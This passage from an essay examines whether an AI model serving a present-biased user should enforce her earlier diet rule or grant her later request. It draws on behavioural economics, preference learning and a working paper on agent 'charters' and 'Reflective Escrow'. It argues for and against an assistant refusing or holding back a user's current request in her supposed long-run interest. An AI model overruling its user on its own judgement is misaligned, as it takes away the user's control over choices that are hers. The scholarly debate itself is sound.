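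The 2 and the 3 are hard to learn from Alice's order alone. If she had no present bias and thought the harm was only 1.5, the burger would also be worth +0.5 to her, and she would place the same order. To tell these cases apart, the adviser needs to know what she chose in advance, which her standing instruction records. A present-biased Alice would have decided against the burger ahead of time, while an unbiased Alice would have decided for it.

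Benthall and Shekman's proposal could also go further than the argument for the planner allows. The long-run criterion corrects beta and leaves delta alone, but the patience they would increase is an ordinary discount factor, which is closer to delta. Someone who has always cared little about next year is not breaking an earlier plan, so an adviser who made her more patient would not be siding with any of her selves.

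### Keeping a project going

The planner often needs help finishing a project. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a project as a graph whose points are stages of progress and whose arrows are tasks, each with a cost. The person receives a reward at the end. At each point, she counts the next task at its full cost and multiplies all later costs, and the reward, by beta. She takes the route with the lowest total cost by this count, wrongly expecting to stick to it, and quits if even that total exceeds the discounted reward.

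In one of their examples, a student on a three-week course has to complete two small projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing is worth 16 and beta is 0.5, so she values the reward at 8 until she passes.

- In week one, the cheapest plan is to do nothing yet and then one project a week, at 1 + 0.5 × (4 + 4) = 5. So she does nothing.
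- In week two, keeping to that plan would cost 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, while leaving both projects to the last week would cost 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. She does nothing again.
- In week three, both projects together cost 9, which is more than 8. She drops the course, having spent 2 units of effort for nothing.

If the instructor requires one project by the end of week two, the 5.5 option disappears. She does a project in week two because 6 is less than 8, and another in week three because 4 is less than 8. In total she spends 9 to gain 16.

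Week one is a good time for an assistant to suggest the deadline, because she already plans to do a project in week two, so the deadline rules out nothing she intends to do. Alternatively, the assistant could leave all her options open and change the rewards. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) studies a version of the model with rewards along the way. In that version, a treat worth slightly more than 1 for finishing a project by week two would be enough, because it counts at half its value and so brings the 6 below 5.5.

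The savings plan Save More Tomorrow relies on a similar idea. Employees agree to save more out of future pay rises and can opt out later. According to *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides from the *RES Easter School*, in the first tests 78% of employees joined, 80% stayed in through their fourth pay rise, and average saving rates rose from 3.5% to 13.6% over 40 months. Since employees chose to join, some might have saved more anyway.

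Unfortunately, these methods also work for people who have other aims. *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctoral student with a beta of one third and a reward of 24, which therefore counts as 8. Every route to her degree begins with a task that costs 6. After that she can do three tasks costing 2 each, or one costing 1 followed by either one task costing 6 or two tasks costing 3 and 7. She sets out on the first route, which would cost 12 in all, but changes her mind twice and ends up on the last, which costs 17. Her adviser most wants her to do the later task that costs 6. If he offers her only the route that includes it, the degree seems to cost 6 + (1 + 6)/3 = 8⅓, which is more than 8, so she never starts. If he removes only the task that costs 3, she sets out on the first route and then switches to the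 one he wants, at a total cost of 13.

That is better for her than 17, but an assistant working for the student would instead remove the task that takes 1 unit of effort. She would then stay on the route she had planned, with a total effort of 12. Albers and Kraft give a less benign example, in which parents want their car washed and promise their daughter 10 euros if she washes it and then cleans her very dirty room. With a beta of one third, the whole job looks worthwhile to her at the start. Once she has washed the car, the effort of cleaning the room counts as 6 and the reward as only 3.3, so she stops and her parents pay her nothing. An assistant that uses such methods serves the planner only if she has chosen the goal and can see what the assistant is doing.

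### The charge of paternalism

Alice could fairly ask who put the assistant in charge of her long-run interests. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2005 article addresses two versions of this complaint: that measures meant for people who make mistakes will harm people who don't, and that outsiders know less about a person's tastes than she does. One reply is asymmetric paternalism, which means choosing measures that help people who make mistakes a good deal and do very little harm to those who don't, such as defaults that are easy to change. O'Donoghue and Rabin think it is almost never best to tell people what to do, and only rarely best to ban something.

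They support this with the potato chip example. Suppose the price and the future harm add up to 3, and the government adds a tax of 0.1. Someone with no present bias gives up only chips worth between 3 and 3.1 to her, so she loses at most 0.1 on each bag. Someone with a beta of 0.5 gives up chips worth about 1.5 to her but avoids 3 in price and harm, so she gains about 1.5. An assistant could create a similar small obstacle by asking Alice to confirm an order that breaks her rule. But the time users spend confirming orders can't be returned to them, as tax money can, so a question before every purchase would soon burden unbiased users more than it was worth.

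Instead of refusing, the assistant could also remind Alice of her rule and the reason for it, suggest something else, and then order whatever she confirms. This respects her authority over her own dinner but may not achieve much. In the beta-delta model she already knows the consequences, so she learns nothing new from a reminder and orders the burger. Advice helps if she has forgotten the rule, feels guilty about breaking it or sees tonight as a precedent. It is also less than she asked for, since her standing instruction was to refuse. Having a salad delivered before she gets hungry would probably help more, and she could still order the burger.

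Another reply is to limit this kind of help to areas where a user repeatedly plans one thing, does another and regrets it. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people differ in what tempts them, and that some can't stop eating nuts while others have no trouble. Regret alone is not enough, because the morning after a burger, the pleasure is over and only the harm remains, so Alice might regret even one that was well worth having. A plan she stated beforehand is better evidence, since her morning-after self is no more impartial than her hungry one.

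Plans can be mistaken too, and O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that a measure aimed at one error can make another worse. If Alice eats burgers because she underestimates the harm they do, her plans will contain the same mistake, so none of her earlier selves will object to the burgers. She needs the assistant to give her accurate information about her health.

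## The case for serving the person who is asking now

The opposite view is that the assistant should order the burger. The strongest form of this view covers only conflicts between what Alice wants at different times, where she knows the same facts when she writes the rule as when she asks for the burger, and nobody else gets hurt. The assistant could still remind her of the rule, or correct her if she thought the burger was low in salt, but it would then do as she asked.

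### What entitles the planner to rule

The planner is a self at a particular time, just as the chooser is. When Alice writes her rule on a Sunday evening, she is impartial about Thursday's dinner but not about Sunday's. If she is present-biased, she may well have a burger that night and start the diet on Monday. Thursday's Alice could reasonably object that the self who chose the salads left later selves to eat them.

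In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab thinks duties to oneself are best understood as owed to one's present self, who can also waive them. On this view, if Alice's rule is a promise to herself, the Alice who wants a burger can release herself from it. Schaab adds that such duties can still bind, so the rule still means something even though she can cancel it.

This argument removes the planner's natural authority, but it doesn't give the chooser, or anyone else, a better claim to decide. Having no stake in the outcome usually qualifies someone to judge, and Thursday's Alice also leaves the harm from the burger to her later selves.

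### What the chooser knows

Thursday's Alice knows things that Sunday's Alice could only guess, such as how tired she is and how much she would enjoy the meal. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe two views of such conflicts. Some people trust choices made in advance because they are made away from temptation. Others think that people only appreciate a reward properly in the moment and over-intellectualise it beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice can't settle which view is right.

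*The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2009) argues that outsiders rarely know enough about a person to choose better than she does. It cites a study by Joel Waldfogel, who found that people valued their own purchases 10% to 18% more per dollar spent than gifts they received, even though the gifts came from friends and relatives. Only partners, and possibly grandparents, chose as well as the recipients did. An assistant that has handled Alice's messages for a year may be closer to a partner than to a government in how well it knows her. But the items were mostly things like books and sweaters, so the study shows that people know their own tastes, not that they weigh the future well.

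Hunger alone doesn't put two selves in conflict, and Bernheim and Rangel treat it as part of the outcome. The assistant could therefore ask Alice on Sunday what she would want on an evening when she had missed lunch. If she says a burger, ordering one on Thursday when she is hungry also serves the Sunday self who made the plan. If she still says salad, the disagreement remains even though she knows her hunger better on Thursday, because she already took hunger into account when she answered on Sunday.

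### What an outsider can't see

People often have good reasons for breaking a plan. In a 2020 blog post, *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Rizzo and Whitman Response Part 1*, Rizzo and Whitman point out that a plan may prove harder than expected, or that someone may still be working out what she wants. A few failed diets may be how she learns which diet suits her. They concede that repeatedly making and breaking the same plan could be a sign that she isn't learning.

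Even a direct test of someone's patience can lead an assistant to correct a present bias that the person doesn't have. Ericson and Laibson explain that risk can produce the same pattern of discounting. Suppose a woman with no present bias thinks any promised later reward has a 50% chance of never arriving, and that she will find out within a day whether it will. She values every delayed reward at half, as if beta were 0.5 and delta were 1. On a questionnaire, she would take 50 units now over 90 tomorrow, but 90 in eleven days over 50 in ten. Unlike a present-biased person, she wouldn't reverse the second choice when the tenth day came, because by then she would know that the promise was good.

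The assistant's ignorance doesn't automatically favour granting the request, though, because granting it can also be a mistake. The two Alices place the same order for 2 units of pleasure, but the present-biased Alice faces 3 units of harm and the unbiased Alice faces 1.5. By the long-run criterion, refusing leaves the first Alice 1 unit better off and the second 0.5 units worse off. If the assistant can't tell them apart, it does better to refuse whenever it puts the chance of present bias above one in three. If being overruled harms each Alice by another half unit, the threshold rises to two in three.

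### Whether patience is more rational

Rizzo and Whitman's best-known objection is that favouring the patient self is arbitrary. Their example is a man who multiplies the value of money by 0.8 for a wait from this year to next, and by 0.9 for each later year of waiting. He plans to take $100 in two years over $85 in one, then takes the $85 when the first year is up. He would be consistent if he used 0.9 for every year, 0.8 for every year, or any fixed number in between. Wanting him to be consistent is therefore no reason to prefer the patient correction. In the exercise example, the impatient correction would halve the value of the next day's benefit in every plan. The person would never plan to exercise, so they would never break a plan. By the same logic, an assistant could make Alice consistent by talking her out of her diet.

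One answer is that hardly anyone wants to resolve the inconsistency by becoming more impatient. *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a set of lecture slides, lists plans that people seldom announce, such as exercising less next year or borrowing more on a credit card. Rizzo and Whitman distrust this kind of evidence because someone who says he wants to save more may be expressing a wish that he wouldn't give anything up to fulfil. Later regret isn't decisive either. *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007) notes that people may eventually regret their restraint instead.

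Rizzo and Whitman give more weight to what people do about temptation. A worker who spends his wages on drink may start walking home by a route that avoids the bar, or ask his employer to pay him through the bank. By this standard, Alice's rule deserves weight if she expects the assistant to enforce it, because she is then giving up burgers. If she expects the assistant to give way, the rule is closer to a wish. So the charge of arbitrariness is strong against an assistant that decides how patient its user should be, but weaker if the user has asked it to hold her to a plan. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) discusses Robert Sugden's critique, which goes further and questions whether people have hidden true preferences at all.

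### Two standards that don't pick the planner

Economists have welfare standards that avoid choosing between the selves. One, from early work on present bias, is the multi-self Pareto criterion, under which an outcome is better only if some self gains and no self is worse off.

Bernheim and Rangel judge what is better for a person by what the person chooses. One option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. Conditions are features that affect what people choose but shouldn't affect how an outsider evaluates the options, such as the order of dishes on a menu or the time at which someone chooses. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any standard that ranks more options than theirs must sometimes overrule a choice.

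The exercise session described earlier takes an effort of 6 on Thursday and brings a benefit of 8 on Friday. It is worth +1 to the person on Wednesday, when she can commit herself, −2 on Thursday, and +8 on Friday, when the effort is over. Under the long-run criterion, she should go. The multi-self Pareto criterion gives no ranking, because exercising makes Thursday's self worse off and staying at home makes the other two worse off. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives no ranking either, because she chooses to exercise if she decides on Wednesday and to stay at home if she decides on Thursday.

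The standards come apart in other ways when the benefit changes.

| Benefit on Friday | Value on Wednesday | Value on Thursday | Long-run criterion | Multi-self Pareto | Bernheim and Rangel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −4 | Stay at home | No ranking | Stay at home |
| 8 | +1 | −2 | Exercise | No ranking | No ranking |
| 14 | +4 | +1 | Exercise | Exercise | Exercise |

With a benefit of 4, the session isn't worth the effort and she would never choose it. The multi-self Pareto criterion still can't rank staying home above going, because Friday's self would gain 4 and no longer cares about Thursday's effort. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can, because Friday's self never gets to choose. It fails to rank the two only when the benefit is between 6 and 12, where she plans to go and then doesn't. Unfortunately, those are the cases in which an assistant gets conflicting instructions.

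### Getting more out of the choice-based criterion

Over longer periods, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks even fewer options than the table suggests, because it covers every situation in which the person could choose, including ones with several steps and other temptations. If she could first commit herself on Monday, the criterion would give no ranking even with a benefit of 14. All her selves would rather exercise than stay at home, but a sophisticated person might still commit on Monday to staying at home, because keeping the session open would expose her to a midweek temptation that left her worse off than either exercising or staying at home. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion may be of little use for long-range decisions such as retirement saving.

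Bernheim and Rangel suggest ignoring some choices when judging a person's welfare. The easiest to exclude are those in which people misunderstand their options, as when American visitors to Britain look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. Bernheim and Rangel apply the same reasoning to addiction, arguing that drug cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made away from those cues are a better guide. In the beta-delta model, however, Alice understands both the burger and the salad, so this reasoning doesn't justify ignoring her order. The assistant would need evidence that the smell of a burger distorts her forecasts in a similar way.

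Another refinement counts only choices that settle everything at once and ignores those made in stages. This gives the earliest self surprising power. If the person has to book the session on Wednesday, at an effort of 0.1, and then decide later whether to go, only her Wednesday self can choose between doing both and doing neither. Doing both is worth −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 to her, and no later choice can contradict hers, so the criterion recommends exercise. Once she has booked, she only has to decide whether to go. Her selves disagree about that, so the criterion again gives no ranking. Bernheim and Rangel see the refinement as some support for the long-run criterion. But it would be little help to an assistant at dinner time, when only the decision to go remains.

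They also consider following whatever the person chooses most often, but the answer depends on what one counts. Counting days favours the planner, but counting decisions may favour the chooser, since Alice picks a dinner every evening and seldom writes a rule. Alice cannot settle the matter impartially by saying in advance which of her choices should count, because she would also be making that choice when the burger is not in front of her.

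### Acting when the criteria are silent

An assistant has to either order the burger or not, even when a welfare criterion doesn't rank the two options. By Bernheim and Rangel's standard, neither ordering it nor refusing is a mistake, because Alice chose both. Leaving the options unranked is useful to the extent that it stops designers from presenting their own views about patience as Alice's, but they still need another way to decide what to build.

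*Behavioral Welfare Economics* offers a possible tie-breaker, a working presumption in favour of choices that affect only the chooser. But the presumption is strongest when people are well informed and sufficiently free of bias, and the dispute is about whether Alice is free of bias.

A better use of the multi-self Pareto criterion is to look for another option that every self prefers. Suppose the person in the exercise example has saved a film for Friday that would give her 4.2 units of enjoyment. If she exercises on Thursday and watches the film that evening instead, the combined change is worth −6 + 4.2 + 0.5 × (8 − 4.2) = +0.1 to Thursday's self. It is still worth +1 to Wednesday's self, and it is worth +3.8 to Friday's. All three selves now prefer exercise to the original evening at home. Rasmusen (2012) considers letting gains to some selves compensate others, but warns that such transfers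 bring their own problems. Here, Thursday's self would do even better by watching the film and skipping the gym, so the assistant would have to withhold the film until she had exercised.

### Who gets the last word

Schelling's model of rival selves suggests that deferring to the latest request isn't neutral, because it gives power to whichever self speaks last. In *The Social Discount Rate*, Caplin and Leahy (2000) argue that a government should count all of a person's selves, and they call giving full weight to her current self a "dictatorship of the present". Their argument doesn't justify Alice's rule, because the dictator in their model is the self who makes the plan at the start, and a rule that bound every later Alice would give the same power to the Alice who wrote it.

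Caplin and Leahy would have the selves compromise, but that also has difficulties. If Wednesday's, Thursday's and Friday's selves have equal weight, the exercise session scores 1 − 2 + 8 = +7. If the benefit were only 5, the session would still score −0.5 − 3.5 + 5 = +1, even though it takes an effort of 6, because Friday's self ignores effort already made. Caplin and Leahy accept that taking later selves seriously can mean valuing later enjoyment above earlier enjoyment.

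A defender of the chooser can reply that Alice is free to reinstate the rule on Friday, so deferring to the latest request lets each self govern in turn. This is a good answer when she can easily undo the decision. For example, she loses very little if she cancels a monthly transfer to her savings on Thursday and restores it on Friday. But it is a poor answer when every self makes the same choice, as when someone puts off exercise until tomorrow every day and never exercises.

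Some decisions are also final whether the assistant helps or refuses. Friday's Alice can't undo eating the burger, and if the assistant refuses, Thursday's Alice can't get that dinner back. With a single meal, either loss is small, and the Alice who is choosing has a good claim to decide. If she asks the assistant to empty her pension, waiting a day would usually do her little harm and would give a later self time to object.

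## The objection that there is no true self inside to serve

The case for the planner treats Alice's burger order as a departure from what she really wants. Some economists doubt that she has any such underlying preference. Many of their colleagues work out what someone would have chosen without errors of reasoning and treat that as what the person wants. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) raises this doubt about that method.

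Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein illustrate the method with a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter. The director has to put something at the front, and Thaler and Sunstein advise her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". She can't infer that judgment from their choices, because the choices depend on where she puts the food. She has to work out what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The long-run criterion makes a similar adjustment for Alice by setting beta to 1.

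Infante and colleagues call this imagined chooser the inner rational agent. It sits inside a shell of ordinary human psychology, which gives it poor information and fails to carry out its decisions, and economists treat its preferences as the person's own. Infante and colleagues object that psychology explains the errors, but nobody has explained how the error-free reasoning is supposed to work. Dividing the mind into system 1 and system 2 doesn't explain it either. System 2, the reflective side, evolved later as an addition to system 1, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to reach consistent decisions alone.

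In one of their examples, students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 if they already owned it and could sell it, but at $3.12 if they were choosing between the mug and money. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first figure is too high or the second too low. Read and van Leeuwen's study of snacks provides another example. Workers choosing a snack for a fixed time a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. This is a problem for anyone who wants to serve the planner, because people planned differently at different times of day even though nothing immediate was at stake. If Alice is like them, the rule she writes after Sunday lunch may differ from the one she would have written at five o'clock.

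Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as when confusing tariffs lead households to pay more than they need to for the same energy. But comparing prices doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the better choice.

### Why perfect reasoning might not settle it

Suppose that an ordinary man called Joe takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, cream cake or fruit. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. Would he choose the same dessert wherever it stood?

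He knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank them, he also has to decide how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that reasoning must always produce an answer. If his reasons favour the fruit, his self-control lets him resist the cake. But if they favour neither, he feels drawn to whichever dessert is at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking it. So he might choose differently on different days, just as Joe does.

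A defender of the method could insist that a fully rational person must be able to rank any two options. SuperReasoner would then have to make up any missing preference, arbitrarily if necessary, so it would not be one that Joe had all along.

Something like this happened to the statistician Leonard Savage, who preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice. He redescribed all four options as draws from the same hundred lottery tickets, reconsidered his preferences and reversed the second one, feeling that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

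Their argument shows only that a single true preference need not exist, not that it never does. Alice is also a harder case for them than Joe, because Joe has never asked anyone to keep him away from the cake. They accept that a two-system model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They would also let economists adjust inconsistent choices to fit a model, as long as nobody presents the result as the person's real preferences. An assistant could likewise use a beta of 1 as a simplification, but its designers couldn't then justify a refusal by saying that it corrected Alice's mistake.

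### Owning a change of mind

Sugden proposes that we stop looking for the right preferences and value people's opportunities instead. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden, 2005) details his main example, in which a man can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. The ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. He thinks it is worth more than £11 when he is unhappy and less than £9 when he is happy. He can't predict his moods, so he may well buy the ticket, sell it and lose £2.

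If we treat the two moods as two selves and average their welfare, it is always best to stop him either from buying or from selling, whatever weight each self gets. Sugden suggests thinking of him as one continuing person, made up of whichever self is acting at the time. He bought when he wanted to buy and later sold when he wanted to sell. He can admit that he lost money and still regard both decisions as his own. Each time, he had two options and might have wanted either, so taking one away would have been a loss to him. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden compares this to delegating future decisions to oneself. It doesn't commit anyone to acting on impulse, because the later self is free to deliberate.

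An assistant built on this idea would order Alice's burger. Unlike an assistant that sides with the momentary chooser, it wouldn't need to assume that she knows best at dinner time, since her diet rule and her order are equally hers. It would show her every restaurant and keep her diet as a setting that she could turn on or off whenever she liked.

An assistant that followed Sugden's theory would have no reason to offer Alice a setting she couldn't turn off. In that theory, the ability to restrict oneself has no value, because a restricted set of options contains nothing that the full set lacks. This is a strange result for a theory about giving people what they want when they want it, since on Sunday Alice wants the assistant to refuse her on Thursday.

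Sugden designed his theory for public policy, and he doesn't object to people restricting themselves in private. A market will supply restraints to people who will pay for them, along with ways to escape those restraints. So a company could sell Alice a strict diet assistant, and she could still order the burger through another app.

Sugden also sets aside cases where people disavow some of their own preferences, as when a drinker supports laws against making serious decisions while drunk. He suggests treating these cases as a game between the continuing person and "an alien, transient self". When Alice asks the assistant to refuse her, she seems to be disavowing her future requests in this way. Sugden thinks such cases are exceptional, though in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* he concedes that his 2018 book may have been too casual in doubting that they are common.

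### Replies to the critique

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who coined the term "preference purification", defends the practice on different grounds. He thinks people's preferences are usually good evidence of what makes their lives go well, although satisfying those preferences is not itself what makes their lives go well. Purifying preferences means reducing the influence of things that make this evidence unreliable, such as addiction, inattention and weakness of will. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’* that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

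On Hausman's view, an assistant could ask whether Alice's rule or her order is better evidence of what is good for her. That question may be easier to answer than the question of which expresses her true self, but the assistant would no longer be relying only on Alice's judgement. Infante and colleagues mention a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right about the child's health, but the child isn't making a mistake, because she wants the chocolate and will enjoy it.

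Thoma believes that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands the critique, and that there is therefore too little reason to adopt Sugden's more radical theory. She thinks of a person's underlying preferences as those the person would reach by reasoning well from what they currently care about. Sugden replies that what people care about may depend on context as much as their choices do. Alice may sincerely say on Sunday that health matters most, and on Thursday, after a bad day at work, that comfort does.

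*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another way to do without the inner agent, by relying on structural rather than procedural rationality. Roughly, structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she arrived at them. But Alice's attitudes would fit together whether she gave up burgers or the diet, so this standard alone isn't enough to determine which she should give up.

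Bernheim replies that his method discards only choices based on a mistake of fact or logic. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Sugden has little objection to that example, but he does object to an experiment in which Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value the same investment twice, once described by its final payout and once by its rate of return. If someone didn't understand compound interest, the researchers treated the valuation based on the payout as correct. Sugden answers that neither description is more correct than the other, and that people without financial training may not be calculating a payout at all. That may be so, but someone who expects $100 at 7% a year to become $170 in ten years, when it would become about $197, is mistaken about a fact.

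Sunstein replies, as Sugden paraphrases it, that the errors are too obvious and too costly for economists to wait for a definition of error. Sugden responds that if the policy is meant to serve people by their own standards, they have to agree that they are making the error. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print in insurance contracts, so they might welcome a regulator who made companies display the important clauses. Sunstein also supports fuel economy rules for cars because he thinks buyers give too little attention to running costs, but Sugden asks whether the buyers themselves think so.

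Alice does better by this test than the car buyers. If she says her late-night orders are mistakes and asks for help avoiding them, the assistant can act on her judgement without any theory about a rational agent inside her. But she may withdraw that judgement at dinner time. If she says "I know I shouldn't, but order it anyway", she still regards the order as a mistake. But if she says the rule was silly, the assistant has two conflicting judgements from her as well as two conflicting requests.

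### The same assumption in preference learning

Some AI researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers what people want from what they do. The software is usually built on the assumption that people choose well apart from random slips, so it may infer that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit simply likes smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that also allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting as explanations for what people do.

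A simplified version of their main example shows how the inference works. A woman reaches a turning three steps from a donut shop and six steps from a vegetarian café, and heads for the café. After three steps, she is one step from a second donut shop and three from the café, and she goes into the shop and eats a donut. Suppose that a donut is worth 10 to her and that she divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. At the turning, the nearest donut counts as 10/4 = 2.5, so she would head for the café only if it was worth more than 7 × 2.5 = 17.5. Outside the second shop, the donut counts as 10/2 = 5, so she would give in only if the café was worth less than 4 × 5 = 20. The café must therefore be worth between 17.5 and 20 to her, so the program infers that she prefers it, although she ate the donut.

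In a harder test, the program received three walks in which someone chose donuts twice and the café once. It put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, only 54% said that the person preferred the café. Other participants, who saw a single walk and had no background information, explained it by temptation less often than by false beliefs or a plain preference, such as liking the second donut shop better.

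The program finds an inner rational agent because Evans and colleagues built that assumption into it. They define a person's preferences as her utilities before discounting, so eating a donut because it is close can only count as a lapse. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) describes a simulated AI partner built on the same assumption. The partner helps a hyperbolic discounter but treats the undiscounted total of rewards as the true goal. In the first rounds, it tries to follow the best route by that measure, and the simulated human overrides it.

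Even if there is a true preference to find, behaviour may not reveal it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that you generally can't work out what would be best for a hyperbolic discounter just by watching them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a broader result. It describes a person by a reward function R and a decision procedure p, which contains all the person's biases and turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any R, there is some p that would produce the same behaviour, so even someone who knew what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't deduce from this alone what that person values.

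The table gives four explanations of why Alice writes her rule on Sunday and orders a burger on Thursday.

| What she values | How she decides | What the assistant should do on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| A burger brings 2 units of pleasure and 3 of harm | She counts later effects at half | Refuse |
| Writing the rule on Sunday and ordering on Thursday | She always picks what she values most | Order the burger |
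| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she valued | It makes no difference |
| The reverse of the first row, so that harm is good and pleasure is bad | She reverses her values, then counts later effects at half | Order the burger, and another every night |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't choose between these explanations by taking the simplest, as scientists often do when explanations fit the data equally well. The explanations in the second and third rows are about as simple as any can be, because they add almost nothing to a description of what Alice does. The fourth is about as simple as the first, since it only adds a reversal. To rule any of them out, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational.

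They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, and so must share many of these assumptions. Hardly anyone would take the last two rows seriously, but people do disagree about the first two, which are close to the case for the planner and to Sugden's continuing person. An assistant has to choose between those two. Alice's written rule doesn't settle this by itself, because writing it is also something she did. Designers can reasonably assume that a considered instruction is better evidence than an order placed when she is hungry, as long as they admit they are assuming it.

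### How the assistant can create the preference it finds

Asking Alice which of her selves should prevail runs into a problem that Stuart Armstrong describes in a blog post called *Humans are not agents*. In his example, a man doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, but every year he will want to live until the next. He has no settled view about which preference should win. The person who keeps his diary has to book him a meeting with one of two philosophers. One will persuade him to follow his long-term preference and the other his short-term one, and after the first meeting he will never change his mind. The scheduler wants to do what the man prefers, but what he prefers will depend on which philosopher the scheduler books.

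An assistant makes small bookings of this kind whenever it words a question. Alice may answer "Do you want to keep the promise you made yourself?" differently from "It's been a long day, would you like a treat?" Her real case is less extreme than Armstrong's, because she can change her mind again and can get advice elsewhere. But if an assistant asked the first question every night for a year, its user might well come to side sincerely with her planner, and its designers could then cite her as proof that they were right.

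Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI developers should expect this. They review research suggesting that people often form their preferences on the spot, from whatever the question and the setting bring to mind, so even measuring a preference can change it. They propose judging an AI system by how it changes what people want over time, and they want those changes to be coherent, free of manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. Sugden would probably object to requiring coherence and endorsement, because he doesn't think people need consistent preferences, or a higher-order judgement in favour of them, for their choices to be their own.

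The condition about manipulation is easier to accept, and an assistant could partly check it. It could ask Alice about her rule in both wordings and at different times of day, including when she is hungry. The same answer each time would be some evidence that the view was hers and not a product of the question.

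## Letting users bind the assistant in advance

The designers of an assistant may not need to work out what Alice truly wants or decide which of her selves should win. When she writes her diet rule, the assistant could ask whether the rule should still apply if she objects to it later. If she says yes, the assistant becomes a commitment device, and on Thursday it refuses her request for a burger because she told it to.

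The Alice who says yes is still the planner, so this answer isn't impartial between her selves. But it gives her less to complain about on Thursday. She can still say she has changed her mind, but not that a company imposed its own view of patience on her.

### A loyal agent with a divided employer

Schrage's working paper *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* (August 2026) applies Schelling's idea of rival selves to AI agents in the office. It opens with a chief financial officer who clears seventeen recommendations from AI agents after midnight, before an earnings call. The self that set the quarter's priorities might have reviewed them more carefully than the self that wanted an empty queue.

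Schrage worries that even a perfectly loyal agent can serve the wrong self, because one person wants different things at different times and the agent "allies with whichever self holds the prompt". This differs from economists' usual worry that an agent will put its own interests ahead of its employer's.

The proposed remedy is a charter, a set of standing instructions about what the agent should do, what it should question and when it needs permission. A sample charter for the CFO forbids the agent to treat "my latest instruction as automatically superior" to earlier, deliberate commitments. When a request conflicts with one of these, the agent has to show the CFO the commitment, the new request, the evidence and the downsides of going ahead. For important decisions, the agent asks whether an assumption, success criterion, constraint or trade-off has changed, rather than just offering a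 "confirm" button. If nothing has changed, it says so.

In Schrage's scheme, a self counts as real to the extent that it can bind or overrule the others, and no master self stands above them. The charter gets its authority from how the person wrote it, which means deliberately, away from temptation, and with a willingness to let later results count against it. This is close to O'Donoghue and Rabin's case for the planner and has the same gap, since someone writing a charter on Sunday is away only from Thursday's temptations. The willingness to consider results is a useful addition because it lets Thursday's Alice challenge the rule with evidence.

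For the most consequential conflicts, Schrage suggests "Reflective Escrow". The agent finishes the work but holds the result until the user submits a revised request that changes one of those same four things. The agent also records what the user committed to, what it proposed and what happened in the end. If the CFO changes one of the seventeen recommendations, the recorded deference rate is 16/17, or about 94%. Schrage concedes that this rate can't distinguish an expert who trusts a good agent from someone who has stopped paying attention.

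### A contract renewal at eleven at night

In Schrage's worked case, an agent handles supplier renewals, and its charter requires it to flag any renewal "over 5%" (presumably a price rise of more than 5%) before accepting. At 11 p.m., the CFO who set that limit tells the agent to accept one that exceeds it. The agent "doesn't comply or refuse", but logs that the renewal exceeds the threshold and that the CFO has asked for an override.

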